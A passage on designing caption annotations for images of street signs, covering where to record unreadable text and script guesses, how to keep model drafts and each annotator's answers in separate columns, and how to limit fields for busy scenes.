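If the first annotator can't read a sign, they record this in a separate field rather than in the caption. If captions contained "a sign I can't read", a model could learn to write this about Georgian signs even if it could read them. The guess "perhaps Thai" also stays out of the caption, but it can be used to choose someone to read the sign and to check how often such guesses are right.

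If a model supplied a draft, another column should contain its original output, so that researchers can see what the reader changed. The first and second annotators' answers should also have separate columns. Together, those two columns show that an English-speaking annotator noticed the sign, judged it clear and misidentified its script, which researchers couldn't tell from the finished caption alone.

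Ten fields would be too many for every sign on a busy street. A project could require them for the largest signs and any that identify a place or give a warning, and ask only the first three questions about the rest. If no one who reads Georgian is available, the second column stays empty, and a later team can search for entries marked both "clear" and "can't read" and skip the blurred signs.
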